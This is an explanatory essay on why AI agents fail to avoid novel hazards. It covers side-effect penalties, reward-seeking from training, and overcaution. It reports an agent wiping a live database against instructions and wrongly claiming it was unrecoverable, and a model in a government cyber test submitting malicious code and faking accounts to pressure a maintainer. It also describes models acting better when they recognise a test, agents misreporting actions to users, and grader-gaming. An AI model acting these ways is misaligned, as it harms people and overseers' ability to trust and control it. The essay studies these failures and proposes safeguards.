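A common test is a small grid in which a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing it one way wedges it in a corner, and the agent can never get it out. Another route takes two more steps but leaves the box where the agent can push it back. Suppose that each step costs 1 point, that the agent could originally reach 60 arrangements of itself and the box, and that only 12 of these have the box in the corner. If $R$ ignores the length of the journey, wedging the box puts 48 arrangements out of reach:

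$$d = \frac{48}{60} = 0.8$$

The other push gives $d = 0$. If the penalty applies once, at the moment of the push, the agent takes the longer route whenever $\beta > 2.5$ (since $0.8\beta$ must exceed 2), even though no one told it that a box in a corner is bad.

The choice of baseline can give an agent bad incentives. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, even from eating their lunch. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened without it may undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent rescues a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. They avoided both problems in their tests by comparing the effects of each action with the effects of doing nothing for that one step.

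Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. In a simple form, the agent's reward becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

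where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of auxiliary reward $i$ the agent could collect after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Take three auxiliary goals that would be worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 if the agent does nothing, and 0, 0.6 and 0.8 if it wedges the box. The changes are 0.9, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.4, so with $\lambda = 10$ the push costs 4 points. The third goal actually became easier. Relative reachability would ignore a gain like that, but attainable utility preservation penalises it, because an agent that suddenly becomes able to do a great deal more may also be dangerous.

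The early tests used small grids like the one with the box. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife, a collection of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily wreck delicate patterns while doing something else. A single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for agents to finish their tasks with fewer side effects, though they performed somewhat worse. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extended the penalty to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, and gave the penalty priority over the agent's ordinary task.

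Stuart Armstrong has pointed out a loophole: an agent could build a second machine to do the damage while its own options stay close to the baseline. Ebtekar and Cohen have a similar worry about successors without the Golden Handcuffs.

### What the agent's model has to predict

Neither penalty needs a list of hazards, which is an advantage over learned fear. An agent whose model predicts that broken glass stays broken will be careful with a kind of vase its designers never thought of. But $R$ and $Q_i$ are the agent's own estimates of what it could still do, so they are only as accurate as its model of the world.

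In the box example, let $q$ be the probability that the agent's model assigns to the box getting stuck. The expected penalty is $0.8\beta q$. With $\beta = 5$ and $q = 1$, it is 4 points, and the agent takes the longer route. If the agent has only ever pushed boxes that slid back easily, its model might put $q$ at 0.01. With the same box and the same penalty rule, the expected penalty is then 0.04 points, and the agent wedges the box to save two steps.

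A robot with either penalty might have done no better than the people in Goiânia. If its model treated the glowing caesium like any other powder, the robot would predict that it could sweep up any spill, and every state it knew about would still seem reachable. An engineer could program the model to assume the worst about anything unfamiliar, as the pessimistic agents in the theorems do. That would probably help, but the protection would then depend on recognising novelty, which is itself difficult.

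Some serious harms close off very few options. A robot that presses on a patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain, and then lets go, may leave every state in its model as reachable as before. Both penalties also use inaction as the baseline for safety, so neither gives an agent a reason to act when inaction would kill people.

### Varied training and what it rewards

Developers can also let training determine which cues trigger caution, hoping that an agent that has practised in enough different situations will learn caution as a general habit. The outcome depends on which habits training makes more common.

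*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula for this from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Suppose training changes how often a language model gives each answer, but not how much of some trait a given answer has. The average level of the trait, $\bar{s}$, then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer, $w$ is how strongly training selects that answer, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. Say half of a model's answers are cautious, and training selects answers in proportion to how often they are right. If 60% of the cautious answers are right and 40% of the others, the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5, so the cautious share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

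The paper tested the equation on a model that received rewards for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It tracked features inside one layer of the network and trained only the later layers, so the features of any answer could not change. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately described how the average features shifted, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

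By the same arithmetic, caution could spread in training that contains no hazards if it tends to accompany correct answers, which is another reason to doubt the strong form of the claim about danger priors. But if cautious answers are more often incomplete, caution declines, and nothing in a hazard-free training run corrects this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training environments could create one such pressure. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. Splitting them across 10 environments allows 1,000 attempts in each, enough to perfect a trick that works only there. Splitting them across 1,000 environments allows only 10 in each, so the agent gets little practice at any local trick but can still use all 10,000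 attempts to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

Caution might be such a strategy, but so might reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and providing it. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with an earlier toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model sorts practice attempts into those that involve thinking about the reward and those that don't. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score, each improves faster the more the agent uses it, and practice in one environment helps in similar ones. If reward-seeking starts with a small advantage in skill and carries over between environments at least as well as local tricks do, then enough variety makes it dominant, though more variety is needed if reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

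The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not help an agent that is thinking about its reward. It also notes that the same reasoning applies to any pattern of thought that is rewarded in a large enough part of training. Caution is at a disadvantage here because, like inherited aversions, it spreads only if the losses it prevents in the few environments with a hazard outweigh the reward it gives up in all the others. Adding more environments with the same share of hazards doesn't change that balance. Thinking about the grader can increase reward in every environment, because every environment has a grader. Where the grader penalizes recklessness, a reward-seeker will be careful, and it may be impossible to distinguish from an agent that has learned caution. The two would behave differently when faced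 with a hazard that no grader checks for.

Researchers still dispute whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach models what their grader prefers and what another authority, such as users or the law, prefers, then tested which preferences the models followed. The average shift towards the grader was 86% in a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33% in the unmodified model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. A model trained to cheat is a special case, so the Olmo result may be closer to what happens in normal training, though it is only one model. Neither comparison tests the effect of more varied training environments, because the models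 differed only in the amount or kind of reinforcement learning they received.

### The price of breadth

Broad caution causes false alarms in artificial agents, as it does in people. Sanchez and colleagues compare their low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people attach fear to irrelevant features of a bad experience and come to feel always at risk. Howard's *The Irrational Machine* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learned to associate red with fire and so avoids a red car.

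Howard studies agents that plan routes across a grid and add a learned fear cost to some of the squares. An agent can keep avoiding those squares even when it can see the whole map, including a safe and much shorter route. For example, if it adds a cost of 10 to each of three harmless red squares, it will take up to 30 extra steps to avoid them. Because it never enters a red square, it never learns that they are harmless. Damselfish seem to handle this better, since their wariness of new smells fades when nothing bad happens.

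Fear can also trap an agent in a loop. In another of Howard's examples, an agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. It starts on square A, which has a value of 0.1. A's neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the agent moves to the 0.3 square, B. B's neighbours are two squares at 0.4 and A at 0.1, so the agent returns to A and repeats the cycle forever. A penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the previous move would break the loop, because the squares at 0.4 would then score lower than A.

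Such repairs are easy once someone has seen the problem, but Howard doubts they are enough, because each one removes a symptom without changing how the agent learns and plans. The paper proposes evolving worlds that bring out an agent's worst behaviour and using them as tests. This amounts to a second outer loop, which searches for situations the designer didn't think of. It could find many, but only among the worlds the program can generate.

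Overcaution does more harm in some jobs than in others. A delivery robot that takes a long detour around a red car is a nuisance, but a rescue robot that does the same may arrive too late. Because these forms of caution miss different hazards, designers could combine several of them, but the false alarms would also add up.

| Cue | Hazards covered | Hazards missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the moments before a recorded accident | Repeats of past accidents, and new ones that begin in a similar way | Anything that begins differently | Accidents to learn from |
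| Resemblance to a demonstrated approach to danger | Dangers that the demonstrator knows, even if the agent has never met them | Dangers that are new to the demonstrator too | Little or no progress on the task in the one test so far |
| Loss of reachable states | Unlisted hazards, if the agent's model predicts that the change is permanent | Permanent changes the model doesn't predict, and harm that leaves options open | Reluctance to make useful permanent changes |
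| Change in the ability to pursue auxiliary goals | Much the same, plus large gains in the agent's own power | Harm that doesn't affect the auxiliary goals, or that a second machine does | Reluctance to gain useful abilities |
| Whatever paid off across varied training | New situations in which the same habit still works | Hazards that no grader checked for | Many environments, and a risk of reward-seeking in place of caution |

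## AI agents in use and the hazards their training left out

Most AI agents that companies now use are language models with tools attached. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and the tools let it run programs, edit files, send messages and move money. Tools also make its mistakes harder to reverse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but can't recall a sent email or restore a deleted file.

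### Where an agent's caution comes from

Much of an agent's caution comes initially from text. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes accident reports, safety manuals and programmers' stories about wiping the wrong database. The trained network can describe thousands of dangers it has never encountered. But this training scores only prediction, and human writing also contains plenty of recklessness, so the network scores just as well for predicting reckless text as for predicting cautious text.

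Developers train agents by letting a model practise tasks, such as repairing a program, and rewarding it when an automatic check confirms success. The practice tasks are the selection environment, so caution survives if it helps the agent finish them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated worlds without a task and counted how many of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Agents trained only on tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places. Alternating between tasks and exploration, with a separate reward for each, improved performance on both. However, exploration is safe only if mistakes are harmless, and in a live system, an agent that tries a command to see what it does may cause a change that nobody can undo.

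Safety training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, staying within limits and checking with the user before doing something drastic. Its selection environment is whatever examples the developers thought to include. Developers also revise their models after failures and test each version against the last. The selection environment for these revisions is those tests plus any incidents people noticed.

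A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. During a job, its inner loop can learn only from the text in front of it, and all its earlier training acts as the outer loop. Revision is the part of training most like natural selection, because developers compare whole agents and keep some of them, while predicting text is the least like it, because it never tests how an agent behaves. One of these processes can also cover a hazard that another leaves out. For example, programmers often write about accidental deletion, but it may seldom matter in practice tasks, where the machines are disposable.

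### Is training like evolution?

The comparison with evolution became prominent in AI through an argument by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI could take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. They cited humans as a precedent. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough.

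Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replies that humans' sudden gain in capability had a cause that AI training lacks. A human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion small adjustments in a generation, and before culture, almost everything it learned died with it. Pope estimates that if culture saves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers put most of their computing into one long training run, rather than discarding each learner after a small step of an outer search, as evolution does. They therefore don't leave a similar source of sudden gains for a model to use.

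Pope also objects that people today learned in the modern environment from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral one and then moving. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data, whereas a language model in use is one trained system receiving new inputs. On this view, the kibbutz children are poor evidence about language models because they grew up in the new conditions. So are Metoyer's agents, which learned from scratch with the reset button already in place.

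This weakens the evidence from people and animals, but the selection argument doesn't depend on evolution. Training reduces a network's average error over the situations that occur in it, so two networks that behave differently only in a situation missing from training score equally, just as the two reward functions did. But a language model's behaviour in that situation depends on how it generalises from everything else it has learned, which is a much richer basis for caution than a chance mutation.

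Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a replacement, in which an imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a learning algorithm and inborn drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. Her choices were sensible for that world, but when she returns today she is surprised to find ice cream, video games and contraception.

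Since Ev designs her humans deliberately, the story avoids much of Pope's objection to the evolution analogy. It still answers Pope only in part, because it concerns future systems that keep learning and inventing new options on their own. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give high confidence about such systems. But Ev left her humans unsupervised for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that closer supervision would make a big difference if people could keep it up.

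### Text, patches and copies

Text gives language models a possible source of caution that animals lack. People can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Byrnes, summarising the optimists' case, gives the example of being against making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. If developers can give a model such preferences, those preferences may extend to hazards absent from its training tasks. A model can explain why igniting the atmosphere would be bad, although it has never happened. If an agent were also averse to hazards it knew only from descriptions, and this aversion affected what it did, that would count against the strong form of the claim that danger priors cannot anticipate novel catastrophes.

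Developers can also patch a model between versions, using one agent's mistake to change the training of every future copy. A bettong that learns to avoid cats can't put that lesson into the genes of other bettongs.

Until the patch arrives, all the copies share the same gap. If 1,000 companies each employ a different person, and each person independently has a 1% chance of not recognising some hazard, about ten companies are exposed, and there is almost no chance that all 1,000 are. If the companies all use copies of one model that has a 1% chance of the same gap, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed at once. The copies won't all make the mistake on the same day, because they receive different instructions and their outputs vary by chance. But using one copy to check another adds little protection if both have the same gap.

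### A deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission. By the account he posted, the agent then wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also generated a message that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried and was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

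This case is weak evidence about novel hazards, because the danger is one of the most familiar in software. Programmers have written about it for decades, and Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to make changes. The case shows that a warning in the training text, and even an instruction during the task, may not be enough to stop an agent.

### An attack during a safety test

A better-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions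 against outsiders.

Most of what researchers have since learned concerns Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

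In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation to test the obvious explanation, that the model mistook real people for part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were unsound. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, the model often answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

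An agent can evidently describe a danger without being averse to it. Mythos 5 could produce the relevant information when asked and attacked anyway, whereas the visitors to the junkyard in Goiânia didn't know the powder was dangerous. One possible explanation is that the model took the statement about a real person as part of the exercise. In the replays it would have been right, since nobody real was at risk, but that doesn't explain why its direct answers so often suggested otherwise.

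Training on practice exercises may have contributed. If every target in a model's cybersecurity exercises is simulated, attacking harms no one and often earns the reward, while hesitating only lowers the score. The model then learns to treat the look of an exercise as a sign that no one will get hurt, much as polarised light was a reliable cue for water before people built roads. Nobody has shown that this happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four earlier break-ins by Claude models during tests, Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause.

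The September assessment also shows a developer's outer loop at work, which is rarely visible. Audits before release had not revealed the problem, so Anthropic added tests aimed at it, including an exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. The company reports that biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models and tentatively credits changes to the training environments. But AISI's findings suggest a competing explanation, as newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the two organisations disagree over why the newer models behaved better. If the models hold back because they recognise a test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work.

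### Judgements that don't control actions

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open models to find out why a correct judgement can fail to stop an action. They wrote scenarios in which a stated policy prohibited an action the agent could take. In one version of each scenario, the model judged whether to allow or block the action, and in the other it chose what to do next. All three models sometimes answered "block" in the first version but still preferred the blocked action in the second.

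The model's internal state still contained information about safety when the model was choosing. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read safety from that state while the model was judging, then applied the classifier to the state while the model was choosing. At its best, the classifier ranked an unsafe case above a safe one between 76% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

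They then altered the internal state directly. A change that reliably moved the verdict towards "block" affected the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as an equally large change designed to alter the action. In one model, however, an alteration that flipped the written verdict strongly changed the later choice. At least in that model, what the model writes may matter more than the internal state behind it. All three models are much smaller than Mythos 5, so this is only a possible mechanism for AISI's result.

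### Testing whether agents know when to stop

Incidents reveal failures one at a time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing amount or a record that contradicts another, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both earn zero.

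| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Models that were more skilled at the tasks weren't reliably better at judging when to stop. If anything, a model that completed one task in a pair was slightly less likely to hold back on the other.

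About half the tasks required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest required only information. A broad danger prior that responded to lasting consequences would make agents more hesitant about changes. But when these agents should have held back, they refused at nearly the same rate whether the task involved a change (63%) or not (62%). Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received it in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they hadn't.

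The models also failed on many of the same tasks. On 16 pairs, nearly every model did the job correctly, but at most one of the 17 held back when it should have. If each model had an independent 59% chance of holding back on every task, we would expect about 0.002 pairs on which at most one did so. Models from different developers therefore seem to share gaps, presumably because they learn from similar text and similar kinds of tasks. Faulty tasks could explain some, and conceivably all, of the overlap, since human checkers objected to 2% to 6% of a sample, which would be 5 to 16 pairs in the full set.

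Deferring to people can also be risky. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but a later message falsely accuses the agent of a mistake. Agents sometimes destroyed the work by "correcting" it, even when they had recognised the evidence that it was right. They did this more often with work they had just finished than with work supported by saved evidence. An agent that asks a mentor for help, as in the theorems, relies on the mentor being right.

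Both benchmarks use hazards that their designers thought of, so a perfect score would show only that an agent handles familiar kinds of hazard well. A poor score is a reason not to expect the agent to do better with unfamiliar ones.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often AI agents were rightly cautious, because an agent that asks before emptying a database causes no incident to report. Accident investigators likewise never hear about the strange capsule that someone left alone. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the occasions when something could have gone wrong, and that count is usually missing.

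After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, for its September assessment. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a second scan reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the original four, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The two figures are compatible because most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no chance to reach a real system, whereas AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Automated searches can also miss incidents, and an earlier one at Anthropic missed one of the four.

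It is hard to show from an incident report that a hazard was new to a model, because that requires searching the model's training text, practice tasks and safety examples for anything similar, and outsiders rarely have access to all of these. Attacking strangers' computers is not new to a model trained on text about cybercrime. But an authorised exercise with an open route to real people may have been new to Mythos 5. If so, the familiar part of the situation encouraged the attack.

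### The first harm that nobody can repair

Learning from incidents works well when people can repair the damage. The deletion of Lemkin's data led to separate test and live databases, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

A patch can't help with the first incident of each kind, though. Suppose agents will eventually run into 50 kinds of hazard that nobody has prepared them for, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unrecoverable the first time it happens. The chance of getting through all 50 is

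$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Instant, perfect patching would leave this figure at 36%, because it prevents only repetitions. To raise the figure, unprepared first encounters have to become fewer or less severe. Designers can foresee some hazards and remove them from the list. Others may first appear in a milder form, as happened at AISI, where the attack failed but still served as a warning.

### Safeguards outside the agent

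Some protections work even if the agent doesn't recognise the danger. The simplest is to make its actions reversible. A delete command can move files to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent has no permission to empty. If somebody notices in time, they can restore the files, whether the agent was careless, confused or under attack. Sent money and leaked secrets are harder to recover, but delaying these actions gives people time to cancel them.

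Limited permissions prevent some harms altogether. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. A spending limit would block such transfers even if the account held enough. An agent might first be allowed only to read data, then to change test copies, and later to change live data.

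Developers can also release a new version in stages, which reduces the danger when many copies share a gap. If 10 of 1,000 copies run for 30 days and a fault appears on average once per 100 copy-days, the chance of seeing it before the other 990 start is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. For a fault that appears once per 10,000 copy-days, the chance is only 3%. Staged release is much better at catching frequent faults than rare ones, and it still requires the first failure to be survivable.

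Human confirmation adds a check before an agent acts. It relies on the person to recognize a danger the agent may miss, and someone who approves hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them. The request should show the actual command, because an agent's own summary can be wrong, as Lemkin found when his agent wrongly told him that the data was gone for good. An agent may also try to manipulate the person. In the AISI case, the software maintainer was a human check of this kind, and the fake accounts were an attempt to get past it.

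Models often answer correctly when asked whether an action is harmful, so separate software could also prompt the agent with that question before each consequential action and block the action if the answer is yes. This would help with dangers that a model can describe but doesn't avoid. Limits on permissions would still be needed for dangers that the model fails to recognise.

None of these safeguards needs a list of hazards, but people still have to decide which actions are consequential and set up the barriers correctly. The four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment happened after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 cases if the failures were independent, but a single set-up mistake can disable both.
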